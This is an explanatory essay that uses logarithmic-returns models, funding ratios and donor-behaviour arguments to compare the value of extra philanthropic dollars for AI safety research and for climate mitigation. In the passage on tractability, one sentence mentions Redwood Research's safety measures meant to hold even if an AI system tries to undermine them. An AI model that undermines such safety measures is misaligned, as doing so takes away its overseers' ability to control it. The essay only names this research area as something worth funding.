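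The post's author pointed out that the two models agree on Cotton-Barratt's own example. When benefits are equal, a problem's cost-effectiveness is 1 divided by its difficulty. In the field with difficulties 1, 2, 4 and 8, each halving of cost-effectiveness doubles the money the field can use, which is an inverse-square density. Cotton-Barratt accepted the correction. One model had described difficulty and the other cost-effectiveness. The second and third models therefore don't count as independent support for logarithmic returns, at least where benefits are equal. Neither model shows how opportunities in a real field are distributed, a question the post's author left to people who work in particular causes.

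Cotton-Barratt raised another problem that applies to both. If other donors have already funded the best opportunities, the best remaining projects may all be about equally good. The next stretch of the returns curve would then be nearly straight, whatever the shape of the whole curve before anyone gave.

Logarithmic returns also appear in models that don't start from a list of opportunities. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers someone who generates many proposals and keeps the best one. The expected quality of the best proposal rises at most logarithmically with the number of proposals, unless quality is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely good proposals are fairly common. For instance, if quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the best of 10 proposals averages 2.9, the best of 100 averages 5.2 and the best of 1,000 averages 7.5. If quality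 follows a bell curve, the gains shrink even faster.

The same post discusses planning several steps ahead. With three choices at every step, looking one step further triples the number of plans to check. Returns are logarithmic if each extra step improves the plan by the same amount, which the author acknowledges is an assumption. These mechanisms make logarithmic returns less specific to Cotton-Barratt's set-up. They fit research, where people search for ideas, better than paying for more of something known to work.

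### What history can show

If a field's funding grows exponentially, as R = R₀ e^(gt), logarithmic returns imply

V = a ln R₀ + agt

If each doubling of funding buys similar progress, a field whose funding grows exponentially should progress at a steady rate. Cotton-Barratt considers this the easiest prediction to check, because many fields have grown roughly exponentially for decades.

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries increased linearly while the resources of science grew exponentially, and concluded that returns must be logarithmic. In *Epistemetrics*, he names this law after the historian Edward Gibbon. He also explained the pattern by the limits of scientific instruments, though Cotton-Barratt thinks this explanation applies only in fairly restricted areas. Cotton-Barratt found Rescher's work only after his own model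 had predicted the pattern, so he hadn't built the model to fit Rescher's data.

Rescher's finding of logarithmic returns depends on how progress is measured. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested it on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. Counts of first-rate contributors broadly supported the principle, but counts of new formulas, theorems and axioms showed constant or increasing returns.

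A much larger study is consistent with Rescher's view. Physicists in China and the United States analysed 213 million papers from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million patents, and found that knowledge grew linearly while the number of papers grew exponentially, according to Physics World's *Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study* (2024). However, the study's measure of input is papers, and a field can publish more papers without receiving more money.

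Drug development has better data on spending. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has followed a roughly linear path over time, even though resources have risen exponentially. He grants that the loss of easy targets may not fully explain this. Stricter approval rules could also raise the cost of each drug, so the trend may partly reflect regulation.

His other main example is the experience curve, the tendency of a good's cost to fall by a fixed percentage each time its total production doubles. The percentage differs between goods. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern if effort on learning to produce efficiently rises in proportion to production, and if improvements multiply, so that two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. Because the curve describes production, it is evidence about research funding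 only under these assumptions.

Computer chips and crops show a related pattern. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, an economics paper, calculates that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Is Science Slowing Down? (2018)*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, reports the same researchers' results for crops. Research effort rose by a factor of 6 to 24, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept growing at about 1% a year and corn yield growth apparently slowed. A review for the OECD adds that broader measures of American agricultural technology also suggest a slowdown.

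These figures fit logarithmic returns only if one measures progress in percentages. The number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially, so the count of density doublings rose in a straight line while the research effort grew. An engineer can use either scale, but a donor needs one that reflects how much good the progress did. It isn't obvious that the tenth doubling of chip density did people as much good as the first.

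Even where the scale is right, a trend that looks straight is weak evidence for logarithmic returns. *Constant growth rates in response to exponentially increasing inputs is the null*, a forum comment, objects that examples of this kind show inputs growing faster than results, which many other curves would also produce. Suppose funding grows by 5% a year and the good done is proportional to its square root, so that η is 0.5. Over twenty years the good done rises by about 65% and stays within about 3% of a straight line. Twenty years of noisy data on drug approvals wouldn't be enough to distinguish this from logarithmic returns. Over a century the difference would be plain, so the long histories of science are better evidence about the shape of the curve than the shorter industrial records.

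A donor who accepts that returns are logarithmic can also use history to estimate the value of a doubling. Cotton-Barratt gives a hypothetical case in which spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and the research adds six months of healthy life expectancy every decade. A 3% increase in spending then buys 0.6 months. Spending takes about 23 years to double at that rate, so a doubling buys about 14 months. A similar estimate for AI safety would require a measure of progress comparable to life expectancy and a longer record of funding.

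### Where its proponents expect it to fail

Cotton-Barratt expects returns early in a field's life to be higher than the logarithmic curve implies, and thinks they may be lower late in its life. Wagner-Döbler also found that young disciplines depart from the logarithm, with a square-root law (an η of 0.5) fitting them better. AI safety is much younger than climate philanthropy, so the logarithmic formula is more likely to be wrong for it.

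The logarithmic model fails in a different way when benefits are heavy-tailed. If one discovery is worth far more than the next best, most of a field's actual returns come in a single jump, which no smooth curve describes. In that case, Cotton-Barratt recommends going back to the model of one problem with unknown difficulty, or combining the two models. This approach also suits anyone who thinks AI safety depends on finding one reliable method of controlling advanced AI. Returns can still be logarithmic in expectation, but the field might spend money for years with few results, and its past results would be a poor guide to the value of the next dollar.

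Cotton-Barratt has since described logarithmic returns as "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting assumption for someone who knows little about a problem's structure. He gave the example of a COVID vaccine just after the disease appeared. Going from $1 million to $2 million would have had no appreciable chance of solving the problem, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had an appreciable chance. Anyone who knew this had good reason not to assume logarithmic returns. He added that some problems do have logarithmic returns after the fact, because many small contributions solve them, but he considers these a much smaller class.

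On this reading, the more a donor knows about costs, the less weight the assumption of logarithmic returns deserves. Engineers can estimate the cost of replacing a coal plant with solar panels because they have done it many times, but nobody has a similar estimate for making a highly advanced AI system safe. The assumption is therefore a more natural default for AI safety research than for climate projects that repeat a known task. A campaign for a new climate law is closer to the research case because its cost is much harder to predict.

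## What a tenfold to hundredfold gap implies for the next dollar

The funding figures can now go into the formula for AI safety's advantage under logarithmic returns. Let a_AI and a_C be the constants in the two returns curves, and R_AI and R_C the fields' annual philanthropic funding. Then

multiplier = (a_AI / R_AI) ÷ (a_C / R_C) = (a_AI / a_C) × (R_C / R_AI)

The multiplier is how many times as much good the next dollar does in AI safety as in climate mitigation. In the formula, a_AI / a_C is the value of doubling AI safety funding divided by the value of doubling climate funding, and R_C / R_AI is climate funding divided by AI safety funding.

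The midpoint of ClimateWorks' range for 2024 is about $15 billion. Manifund's totals for AI safety, less a few per cent for money it may have counted twice, come to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. If a doubling is worth the same in both fields, the multipliers are

2025: 15 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 27

2026: 15 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 8

A $1 million grant would have raised AI safety funding in 2025 by 0.18%, but would raise climate funding by only 0.0067%. Under logarithmic returns, equal percentage increases buy equal progress, so the grant would buy 27 times as much progress in AI safety as in climate.

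### Break-even values

The same two numbers are also break-even values. At 2025 funding levels, the next dollar does equal good in either field if doubling climate philanthropy is worth 27 times as much as doubling AI safety philanthropy. At 2026 levels, the break-even value is 8 times. The table shows where the next dollar does more good, and by what factor. The last column uses a ratio slightly above the highest one from the strict definition of AI safety.

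| Value of a climate doubling ÷ value of an AI safety doubling | Funding ratio 8 (2026) | Funding ratio 27 (2025) | Funding ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI safety, 8 times | AI safety, 27 times | AI safety, 100 times |
| 10 | Climate, 1.2 times | AI safety, 2.7 times | AI safety, 10 times |
| 30 | Climate, 3.6 times | Climate, 1.1 times | AI safety, 3.3 times |
| 100 | Climate, 12 times | Climate, 3.7 times | Equal |

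A donor who thinks doubling climate funding is worth ten times as much as doubling AI safety funding should therefore have preferred to give to AI safety in 2025 and should slightly prefer climate in 2026, even though their view of each problem hasn't changed.

Much of the disagreement about AI safety is over whether the money achieves anything at all. A donor can include that doubt in the formula by multiplying the value of doubling AI safety funding by the chance that the work succeeds, since 80,000 Hours counts a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a guaranteed 10% reduction in it. Suppose doubling AI safety funding has probability p of being worth as much as doubling climate funding, and is otherwise worth nothing. The 2025 multiplier is then 27p, and AI safety is the better use of the next dollar if p is above about 4%. On the 2026 figures, the threshold is 12%. Someone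 who refuses to act on such small chances can reject the conclusion without disputing the funding data or the assumption of logarithmic returns.

The calculation also assumes that failed work does no harm, which may not hold for AI policy. One forum commenter summarised Luke Muehlhauser, who works on Coefficient Giving's AI grants, as saying that almost all the AI governance projects he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. If failed work can do harm, p has to be higher.

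In 80,000 Hours' scoring system, a ratio of 27 corresponds to 2.9 points and a ratio of 8 to 1.8, so neither gap is enough on its own for a confident ranking. A hundredfold gap corresponds to four points, which is just enough.

### Large gifts

The multiplier applies to one more dollar. A large gift makes the field bigger as donors or grantees spend it, so its later dollars do less good than its first ones. The total good done by a gift of g is

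a ln(R + g) − a ln R = a ln(1 + g/R)

At 2025 levels, adding $1 billion to AI safety produces a benefit of a ln(1 + 1/0.55), or 1.04a, and adding it to climate produces a ln(1 + 1/15), or 0.065a. If the two constants are equal, the gift does about 16 times as much good in AI safety. The multiplier falls from about 27 for the first dollar to about 10 for the last because the gift nearly triples AI safety funding.

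| Gift made within one year | Good done in AI safety ÷ good done in climate, starting from 2025 funding | The same, starting from 2026 funding |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 27 | 8.3 |
| $100 million | 25 | 8.1 |
| $1 billion | 16 | 6.8 |
| $5 billion | 8 | 4.6 |

Some grants are now large enough to noticeably lower the value of the next dollar. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on rigorous methods for making AI systems do what people intend. It is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. If all of it were spent in one year on top of the 2025 total, the field's funding would rise by 29% and, under logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar would fall by 23%.

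Something similar has already happened in global health. Open Philanthropy committed $300 million to GiveWell in 2021 and planned to give about $500 million annually in later years, according to Devex's *3 ways evidence-minded donors can prioritize their giving*. GiveWell lowered its standard to include programmes at least five times as effective as giving cash. Peter Favaloro of Open Philanthropy told Devex that GiveWell's other new donors were moving its marginal cost-effectiveness by a further 20% to 30%, which let it be less picky.

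A donor can reduce this effect by spreading a gift over several years. A billion dollars paid over ten years is $100 million a year, and each instalment would do 25 times as much good as it would in climate if the rest of the field stayed at its 2025 size, but it hasn't. Coefficient also considers money received today more valuable than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

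### Dividing a budget

A multiplier of 27 sounds like a reason to send all the money to AI safety. The logarithmic formula implies something different for the total. Suppose one funder controlled all the philanthropic money in both fields and wanted to maximise

a_AI ln R_AI + a_C ln R_C

with R_AI + R_C fixed. As long as one field has the higher marginal value, moving a dollar into it does some good. The funder should stop when a_AI / R_AI equals a_C / R_C, which means

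R_AI / R_C = a_AI / a_C

The best split gives each field money in proportion to the value of doubling its funding. If doublings are worth the same, each field should get half of the 2025 total of $15.55 billion, or about $7.8 billion. If a climate doubling is worth ten times as much, climate should get ten-elevenths ($14.1 billion) and AI safety one-eleventh ($1.4 billion). Any field whose doubling has value should get some money, because the value of an extra dollar rises steeply as its funding approaches zero.

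Cotton-Barratt reached a similar rule by a different argument. He conjectures that when researchers in a field know how valuable each problem is but not how hard it is, they should work on all the problems at once and divide resources in proportion to the benefits. His model of a single problem, in which difficulty is log-uniformly distributed over a range, gives the same result for problems whose ranges are equally wide.

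Most of the benefit of moving towards the best split comes early. If a doubling of funding is worth the same in both fields, reaching the best split in 2025 would have meant moving $7.2 billion from climate to AI safety, for a net gain of 1.99a. Moving just the first $1 billion would have gained 0.97a, nearly half as much.

The proportional rule applies to total funding. A single small donor can't change the totals noticeably, so under the same formula that donor should put the whole gift where marginal value is higher. Only a very large donor has a reason to split. At 2025 funding levels, a donor with $2 billion who values a climate doubling at ten times an AI safety doubling should give the first $0.95 billion to AI safety, which brings its funding to a tenth of climate's $15 billion. After that, the donor should give about ten dollars to climate for each dollar to AI safety, for a total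 of $1.05 billion to AI safety and $0.95 billion to climate.

If many donors follow the small donor's rule using last year's figures, they can overshoot. If everyone who gave to AI safety in 2026 had held that ten-to-one view, they would have wanted the field to reach about $1.5 billion. Acting separately on the 2025 total, they could easily have taken it to $1.8 billion, at which point the next dollar would have been more valuable in climate. Such donors need current figures on what others plan to give.

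### A shrinking multiplier

If climate funding stays fixed, each doubling of AI safety funding halves the multiplier. AI safety funding would have to double 4.8 times for the multiplier to fall from 27 to 1, where the next dollar is equally valuable in both fields if a doubling is worth the same in each. The growth expected between 2025 and 2026 amounts to 1.7 doublings, so an argument for AI safety that cites an undated funding ratio may already overstate the gap by a factor of three.

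The multiplier depends on how new money compares with a field's present funding. Coefficient Giving wrote in late 2026 that the new philanthropic money expected in the coming years remains small compared with the scale of the world's tractable problems, which may be true. But another $2 billion a year, though small on that scale, would more than double AI safety philanthropy and cut the multiplier from 8 to about 4.

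The multiplier falls this way only if the value of a doubling stays the same. Coefficient Giving argues that advances in AI have made technical safety research more productive, because researchers can now use better AI systems to test safety methods and check code. It admits it was slow to act on this. In the formula, more productive research means a higher a_AI. For the multiplier to have stayed at 27 while funding rose from $0.55 billion to $1.8 billion, a_AI would have had to more than triple in a year. Nobody has measured a_AI, and Coefficient made its argument while asking other donors for money.

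### What the three-factor product assumes

The good done per extra dollar is by definition the product of importance, tractability and neglectedness, so this holds for any returns curve, even one with no diminishing returns.

Thomas Kwa gives the example of rubbish in a back garden. Say the pile costs $1,000 to clear and every dollar removes the same amount. Doubling the spending clears another 10% of the pile if the owner has already spent $100, and another 40% if the owner has spent $400. Between those two points, tractability rises fourfold and neglectedness falls to a quarter, so their product stays the same and each dollar still removes 0.1% of the pile. Someone who looked only at neglectedness would wrongly conclude that the next dollar had lost three-quarters of its value.

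*Against neglectedness* objects that if the percentages always cancel, they give a donor no information, and one could just as well multiply and divide by any unrelated number. The algebra is correct, so splitting the product into factors is useful only if a donor can estimate tractability more easily than the good done per dollar. Logarithmic returns make tractability easier to estimate, because an estimate made when a field was small still holds once the field has grown.

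The shape of the curve also matters when someone assumes, for lack of better information, that a doubling is worth the same in both fields. If both fields had a curvature of 0.5 and the same constant k, doubling climate funding would be worth 5.2 times as much as doubling AI safety funding at 2025 levels, because climate is the larger field. The multiplier would then be 5.2 instead of 27. A donor who had estimated the value of each doubling directly, at today's funding, would get 5.2 without knowing the curvature.

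The philosophers William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a version of the framework that replaces neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how the work already under way affects the value of more work. According to *ITN framework*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, their version also covers problems with constant or increasing returns, while the usual one suits diminishing returns, especially logarithmic ones.

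### How much tractability can differ

Calculating the multiplier still requires a value for a_AI / a_C, which combines the importance of the two problems with their tractability. On 80,000 Hours' tractability scale, doubling the resources spent on a problem could solve anywhere from 0.01% of it to all of it, a range of 10,000 to 1. Differences that large could outweigh any funding ratio in the table, but Kwa argues that the real range is far narrower.

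Kwa starts from a conversation in which one person thinks cause A is 300 times as large as cause B. The other replies that A might be 100 times less tractable, so B should still get a third as much money as A. This reply splits money in proportion to size times tractability, which gives A three times as much as B (300 ÷ 100). Kwa objects that a hundredfold difference in tractability is a much stronger claim than people realise.

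His baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved each time its resources double. A problem ten times less tractable has a 1% chance per doubling, so a 10% chance of solving it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. He thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. He expects that 1,000 times the present effort would give humanity a far better than 10% chance even of starting a colony on Mars. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but important problems that easy rarely stay unsolved. Most problems therefore fall between 1% and 100% per doubling, a hundredfold range. In practice he allows for a 100- to 1,000-fold range among problems that people spend time analysing.

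The test is whether a thousand times a field's current funding would have at least a 10% chance of solving its problem. For climate philanthropy, that would be $15 trillion a year, nearly seven times what the world invests in clean energy, and it is hard to believe that climate wouldn't pass. For AI safety, it would be $550 billion a year, based on 2025 funding. AI safety probably passes too, but less clearly, since money can't buy extra years before advanced AI arrives.

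Even if both problems are within Kwa's range, the range is wide enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose they are equally important and doubling AI safety philanthropy solves only 1% of the AI safety problem. At 2025 funding levels, the next dollar does equal good in either field if doubling climate philanthropy solves 27% of climate change. At 2026 levels, the figure is 8%. A donor might well find 27% implausible for another $15 billion a year, but 8% is less implausible.

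One commenter asked Kwa whether he was assuming his conclusion, since he supposes that each doubling of resources solves a similar share of the problem. Kwa replied that he assumes a single problem's tractability doesn't change much as it receives more money, while his conclusion compares different problems. The distinction is real, but the assumption alone doesn't imply the conclusion. A problem could have perfectly logarithmic returns and a 0.001% chance of a solution per doubling. Kwa's lower limit on tractability comes from his judgement about what 1,000 times the resources could do.

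Another commenter used the three-factor product to look for a counterexample. If two problems are equally important and the next dollar does the same amount of good in each, but one has a thousandth of the other's funding, their tractabilities must differ by a factor of 1,000. The algebra allows this, so a narrow range of tractability has to come from facts about the world. Kwa answered with the model of a single problem of unknown difficulty, and accepted that it stops applying when people know how hard a problem is.

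In a third exchange, Kwa described a school pupil who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it, and thought the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%. A commenter disagreed, because a pupil who has tried every method they know has good evidence that the problem is beyond them. Kwa said he kept changing his mind, and conceded that for some kinds of problem the chance could easily be below 1%. He thought it mattered whether the pupil could learn new methods, and an academic field working on AI safety seemed to him less likely to get stuck than one pupil.

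Kwa also lists exceptions, saying that a problem can be far less tractable if it has no solution even in principle, if its returns are far from logarithmic, or if nobody has a plan of attack. He quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that physicists at Bell Labs never worked on time travel or teleportation because they had no way to begin. AI safety may be partly in this position. A commenter recalled Rob Bensinger saying that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, saw no promising way to attack the core of the problem. Other parts of the field do have plans, such as Redwood Research's work on safety measures meant to hold even if an AI system tries to undermine them. Someone who agrees with the institute could put the value of a doubling near zero for the core problem and much higher for the rest.

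Another commenter suggested that the narrow range partly reflects how people define problems. Fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, but nobody calls world hunger more than 90% solved. People redefine a problem so that most of it remains, which makes the share solved by a doubling look similar across causes. This doesn't change the product of importance and tractability, because a smaller problem is also less important. Similar tractability therefore doesn't help a donor who still has to estimate importance.

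### How funders use the argument

Open Philanthropy's global health grantmakers use a minimum standard, called a bar, to do what Oehlsen describes as equalising marginal returns. They fund a grant if they expect it to do more good per dollar than the bar, and otherwise save the money. If they repeatedly fail to find enough grants that clear the bar, they lower it. In 2021 the bar was 1,000 times the value of giving a dollar to someone with an income of $50,000, or one extra year of healthy life for every $100. If each programme applies the same bar, their marginal values end up roughly equal without anyone drawing a returns curve.

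When nobody yet knows what grants to a cause could achieve, Oehlsen divides spending on it by the size of the problem. Philanthropists spend about 45 cents on lead poisoning for each year of healthy life it destroys. They spend roughly 100 times as much for each year lost to malaria and tuberculosis, and at least 1,000 times as much for each year lost to cancer. This method uses the proportional split as a screening test. If returns were logarithmic and tractability equal, the best allocation would spend the same amount per year lost on every disease, so a very low figure suggests cheap opportunities that others have missed. Oehlsen cautions that the comparison doesn't measure tractability. Her account also leaves out catastrophic risks, so it doesn't explain how the organisation sets its AI safety budget.

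Other parts of the organisation also judge grants against a bar. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026), about its grants to groups that promote effective giving and careers, accepts that extra money for mature grantees may bring lower returns than their early funding did. Coefficient Giving plans to keep expanding them because the returns are still well above its bar. A funder that reasons this way can increase its budget for a field while the field's multiplier is falling.

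80,000 Hours gives the gap less weight than its formula suggests. Replying to a reader in the comments on *Against neglectedness*, it agreed that factors such as indirect effort and differently shaped returns probably narrow the difference between AI safety and climate change. It didn't think these factors reversed the order, and overall it already saw a smaller difference than its scores implied.

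The value of the next dollar also depends on who gives it. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving said it could usually offer outside donors AI safety grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal grant of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money. Good Ventures declines to fund some work that Coefficient thinks is excellent. Many grantees also want most of their income to come from other sources, so a dollar from someone else can allow them to accept another dollar from Good Ventures. If Coefficient's estimate is even roughly right, a donor who can fund what Good Ventures won't does more good per dollar than one would estimate from the field's total funding.

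## The view that the gap itself tells us something about returns

The 2025 multiplier of 27 assumes that a doubling of funding is worth the same in climate mitigation as in AI safety. A donor without better information might start with that assumption, but other donors may have given more to climate because they know its opportunities are better. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum builds this objection into a simple model, which keeps logarithmic returns but lets other donors' choices depend on what a field can achieve.

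### If every donor were well informed

Suppose all donors share the same values, know the same facts and give where the next dollar does the most good. They would move money between fields until each field's funding was proportional to the value of doubling it. A 27-fold gap would then mean that doubling climate funding is worth 27 times as much as doubling AI safety funding, and the multiplier would be 1.

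In that world, a donor comparing fields that already have funding could learn nothing about the value of the next dollar from their size. Fields with no funding would be worse than the rest, because somebody would have paid for their first project if it had been good enough. Once those fields are included, low funding would be a bad sign. This last step conflicts with the post's logarithmic model, in which no field would stay unfunded. AI safety already has funding, so only the first conclusion, that a field's size is uninformative, could apply to it.

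The choice of field would also matter less than it seems. Holden Karnofsky points out in GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013) that progress against malaria may lead other philanthropists to move on to other problems. The more closely donors follow marginal value, the more a gift to one field helps the others.

The post treats this as an extreme case. It claims that, in practice, donors are partly informed and partly share each other's values, which is enough to shrink the multiplier.

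### The model

Split the constant a in the logarithmic formula into two parts, w and u:

V = (w + u) ln R, and marginal value = (w + u)/R

Here w is perceived worth, the donor's estimate of the field's importance and tractability. The unknown worth, u, is the difference between the field's actual worth and that estimate. It can be positive or negative, and it averages zero for a donor who estimates well.

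If other people's giving is unrelated to u, the expected marginal value is w/R, and the funding gap counts in full. Their giving would be unrelated to u if they gave at random, or if they gave carefully but had values unrelated to the donor's.

If other people know something about u, large fields will tend to have a higher u than small ones. The expected marginal value is then

(w + average u among fields with funding R)/R

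Small fields have a negative u on average. A smaller budget may still raise the expected value of the next dollar, but by less than 1/R implies. Comparing only fields that look equally important and tractable doesn't remove the problem, because that controls for w but not u.

In the three-factor framework, this correction belongs in tractability. If other donors are informed, less crowded problems should have lower tractability scores on average. According to the post, however, 80,000 Hours gave nearly the same tractability score to every problem on its list.

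### How far the multiplier could fall

Suppose a donor estimates that doubling either field's funding would do 27 units of good. If the climate estimate is right, the multiplier falls to 5 only if doubling AI safety funding would really do 5 units of good, which means the donor overestimated it by a factor of 5.4. The multiplier falls to 1 only if the doubling would do 1 unit of good, an overestimate by a factor of 27. If the donor overestimated AI safety and also underestimated climate, an error of a factor of 2.3 in each would be enough to bring the multiplier down to 5.

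Because these factors multiply, a logarithmic scale is the natural way to say how much of the gap reflects better climate opportunities. If that share is s, a climate doubling is worth 27^s times as much as an AI safety doubling, and

multiplier = 27^(1 − s)

| Share of the gap that reflects better climate opportunities | Multiplier in 2025 (27-fold gap) | Multiplier in 2026 (8-fold gap) |
|---|---|---|
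| None | 27 | 8 |
| A quarter | 12 | 4.8 |
| Half | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Three-quarters | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

So for the multiplier to be 5, just over half of the 2025 gap would have to reflect better opportunities. At 2026 funding levels, less than a quarter of the gap would be enough.

For a donor who starts with equal estimates for the two causes, this objection can at most remove AI safety's advantage, because even perfectly informed donors would only have made the two marginal values equal. The donor would need another reason to think the next dollar does more good in climate, such as a belief that donors have underfunded climate even relative to AI safety.

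### Looking for reasons unrelated to impact

The post proposes that, instead of looking for neglected fields, a donor should look for fields that get little money for reasons unrelated to what the money would achieve. Its main example is a difference in values. If other donors care less about future generations than this donor does, they will give less to work that protects those generations, however good the opportunities are. In the model, if such differences are unrelated to u, the part of a funding gap that they predict keeps its full effect on marginal value.

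Suppose value differences account for a factor of nine in the 27-fold gap, leaving a factor of three unexplained. The multiplier is 9 if that remaining factor is entirely due to better climate opportunities, and 27 if none of it is.

Unusual values complicate the inference from a funding gap to returns, though. In the comments on GiveWell's post, Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, argued that charity should look less efficient to anyone with unusual values, such as someone who cares a great deal about insects. Karnofsky agreed, but added that introspection isn't perfectly reliable, so people who find a wonderful opportunity that everyone else ignores, and can explain this only by an extreme difference in values, have some reason to doubt their values. Tomasik replied that the amount of doubt should depend on how far people's values are converging on the same target, so a donor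 who thinks values are largely arbitrary can disregard the disagreement.

Habit, geography, novelty and reputation can also affect funding, and they don't raise that difficulty. Climate may have received money, and AI safety may have missed out on it, for such reasons unrelated to impact.

### Why climate gets the money it does

There is little direct evidence of why climate donors give. An interviewee in Fortune (2022) said that younger members of wealthy families were pushing for more climate funding because they had learned the science at school and expected to live with the consequences. Those reasons are partly a judgement about importance and partly personal concern, and are not based on comparing what the next dollar would do in another field.

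The largest climate funders seem well informed about each other. According to The Ecologist's *The giving imperative*, the Bezos Earth Fund, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, the Quadrature Climate Foundation and ClimateWorks work closely together to discuss issues and approaches. Environmental funders still vary widely in their appetite for risk and their theories of how change happens. Learning from each other should help them choose among climate projects, but they learn little about AI safety this way.

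There is better evidence on why foundations don't give to climate. Orensten, Malmgren and Lopez (2022), in *Much Alarm, Less Action*, surveyed leaders of American foundations for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research organisation. Of the 188 who responded, 60% called climate change an extremely urgent problem, and most placed it among the three most important problems to address. The response rate was 24%, and leaders with an interest in climate may have been likelier to answer. Among 66 leaders whose foundations didn't fund climate work, the Center for Effective Philanthropy reports these as the commonest reasons:

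- 79% said it wasn't part of the foundation's mission.
- 39% said the board had limited interest or willingness.
- 35% said the problem was too big for the foundation's resources or geographic focus.

Only the last of these has much to do with what a grant would achieve. So donors pass over climate, as well as AI safety, for reasons unrelated to impact. Environmental Funders Network's *What influences wealthy donors to give to different causes* finds that, in research on wealthy people's giving, the environment is always a low priority for donors. Climate looks well funded compared with AI safety, but not compared with philanthropy as a whole.

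Climate philanthropy is also uneven across regions, with more than 70% of the foundation money directed to a single country or region in 2024 going to the United States and Europe. Menon and Dooley report that the imbalance grew that year, and attribute it partly to board restrictions, the cost of complying with rules across borders, and funders' limited capacity to vet groups in unfamiliar places. They also mention a shortage of organisations ready for grants, which would actually limit what money could do.

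If climate donors haven't equalised marginal values between continents, they probably haven't equalised them between climate and AI safety. But the same evidence strengthens the case for climate, because a donor who can give well in Africa, Asia or Latin America may find climate projects much better than those the field's next dollar would fund on average. The multiplier of 27 doesn't account for that option.

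### Why donors avoided AI safety

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that AI safety "seemed a lot weirder" ten years ago, and that people asked why anyone would care about it. Coefficient reasoned that a catastrophe was unlikely but would matter so much that it deserved attention. Berger thinks seeming weird is a disadvantage for a funder. He also says that effective altruism, the movement that shaped Coefficient's interest in AI, has "taken a lot of reputational hits". He has a reason to present his organisation's early bets as farsighted, but he was a bit sceptical of its work on such novel issues himself when he joined.

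General accounts of philanthropy predict this kind of neglect. *Market efficiency of philanthropy*, a reference page, suggests that global catastrophic risks may get too little money because people are insensitive to scale, so a million deaths don't seem much worse to them than a thousand. It also cites Paul Christiano's argument that philanthropists neglect work that won't reliably look like a good idea in retrospect. Preventing an unlikely disaster is work of this kind, because if the disaster never happens, nobody can tell whether the money helped.

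Such predictions can be wrong. GiveWell expected far-fetched risks to have few funders, but then found tens of millions of dollars going into asteroid detection. A foundation had closed its programme on biological threats after US government funding for biodefence rose from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in the 2010 budget. GiveWell concluded that a strange-sounding cause isn't necessarily neglected, and that someone has to check who is working on it. Manifund has since done much of that checking for AI safety with its list, and the total for 2025 was still small.

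It is harder to decide whether weirdness was unrelated to impact. Some donors presumably avoided AI safety because it was embarrassing. Others probably thought that dangerous AI was decades away or that nothing useful could be done yet, which are judgements about importance and tractability. Those judgements may have been reasonable ten years ago, but AI has changed so much that they are weak evidence about what the next dollar would achieve today. Scepticism among donors who have looked at the field recently deserves more weight.

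### Whether donors follow impact at all

The usual reply to the informed-donor view is that most people don't choose causes by marginal value. *How efficient is the charitable market*, a forum post written in response to Karnofsky's, reports that when GiveWell's founders first asked charities for evidence of their results, some said no donor had ever asked before. Their internal reports were so poor that the charities apparently didn't know whether they were helping. *Do people care about 'impact'?*, part of an online work on charitable giving, raises the more basic possibility that a cause-neutral wish to help others doesn't drive most donations.

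Karnofsky takes a middle position. GiveWell had met many well-informed and fairly analytical staff at large foundations, and had struggled to find promising ideas that nobody funded. But he became more confident that choosing causes strategically was "extremely rare, perhaps even nonexistent". If he is right, donors are much better at comparing projects within a cause than at comparing causes, and the informed-donor objection depends on their ability to compare causes.

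The number of donors matters too. Karnofsky observes that one or two idiosyncratic funders can turn an underfunded area into an overfunded one. Coefficient supplied about 70% of the AI safety money on Manifund's list for 2025, so the field's size reflected one organisation's budget more than the judgement of many independent donors. A commenter on the original forum post observed that many experts have usually looked at a company whose shares are cheap, but almost none may have looked at a cause with little funding. The post's author replied that plenty of intelligent people have thought about many familiar causes, including climate change. That is a reason to trust the judgement that climate work is worth funding, but it doesn't establish that the same people examined AI safety and rejected it.

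### The defence of diminishing returns

In the longest reply to the post, a commenter gave reasons to expect diminishing returns in general. One was that very cheap opportunities must run out as spending grows. It might be possible to save a life for $100 in special circumstances, but at that rate a trillion dollars would save ten billion people, more than are alive. The commenter also cited the research on chip density, and the author replied that each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as in the early 1970s.

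The commenter also cited studies suggesting that lobbying works better on issues with little public attention. The author objected that this compares different issues, and doesn't show that a second dollar spent on the same issue does less than the first. Both objections are fair, but the exchange leaves the main argument untouched, because the post's model already has logarithmic returns. (The author separately doubts that returns always diminish, a question about small fields.)

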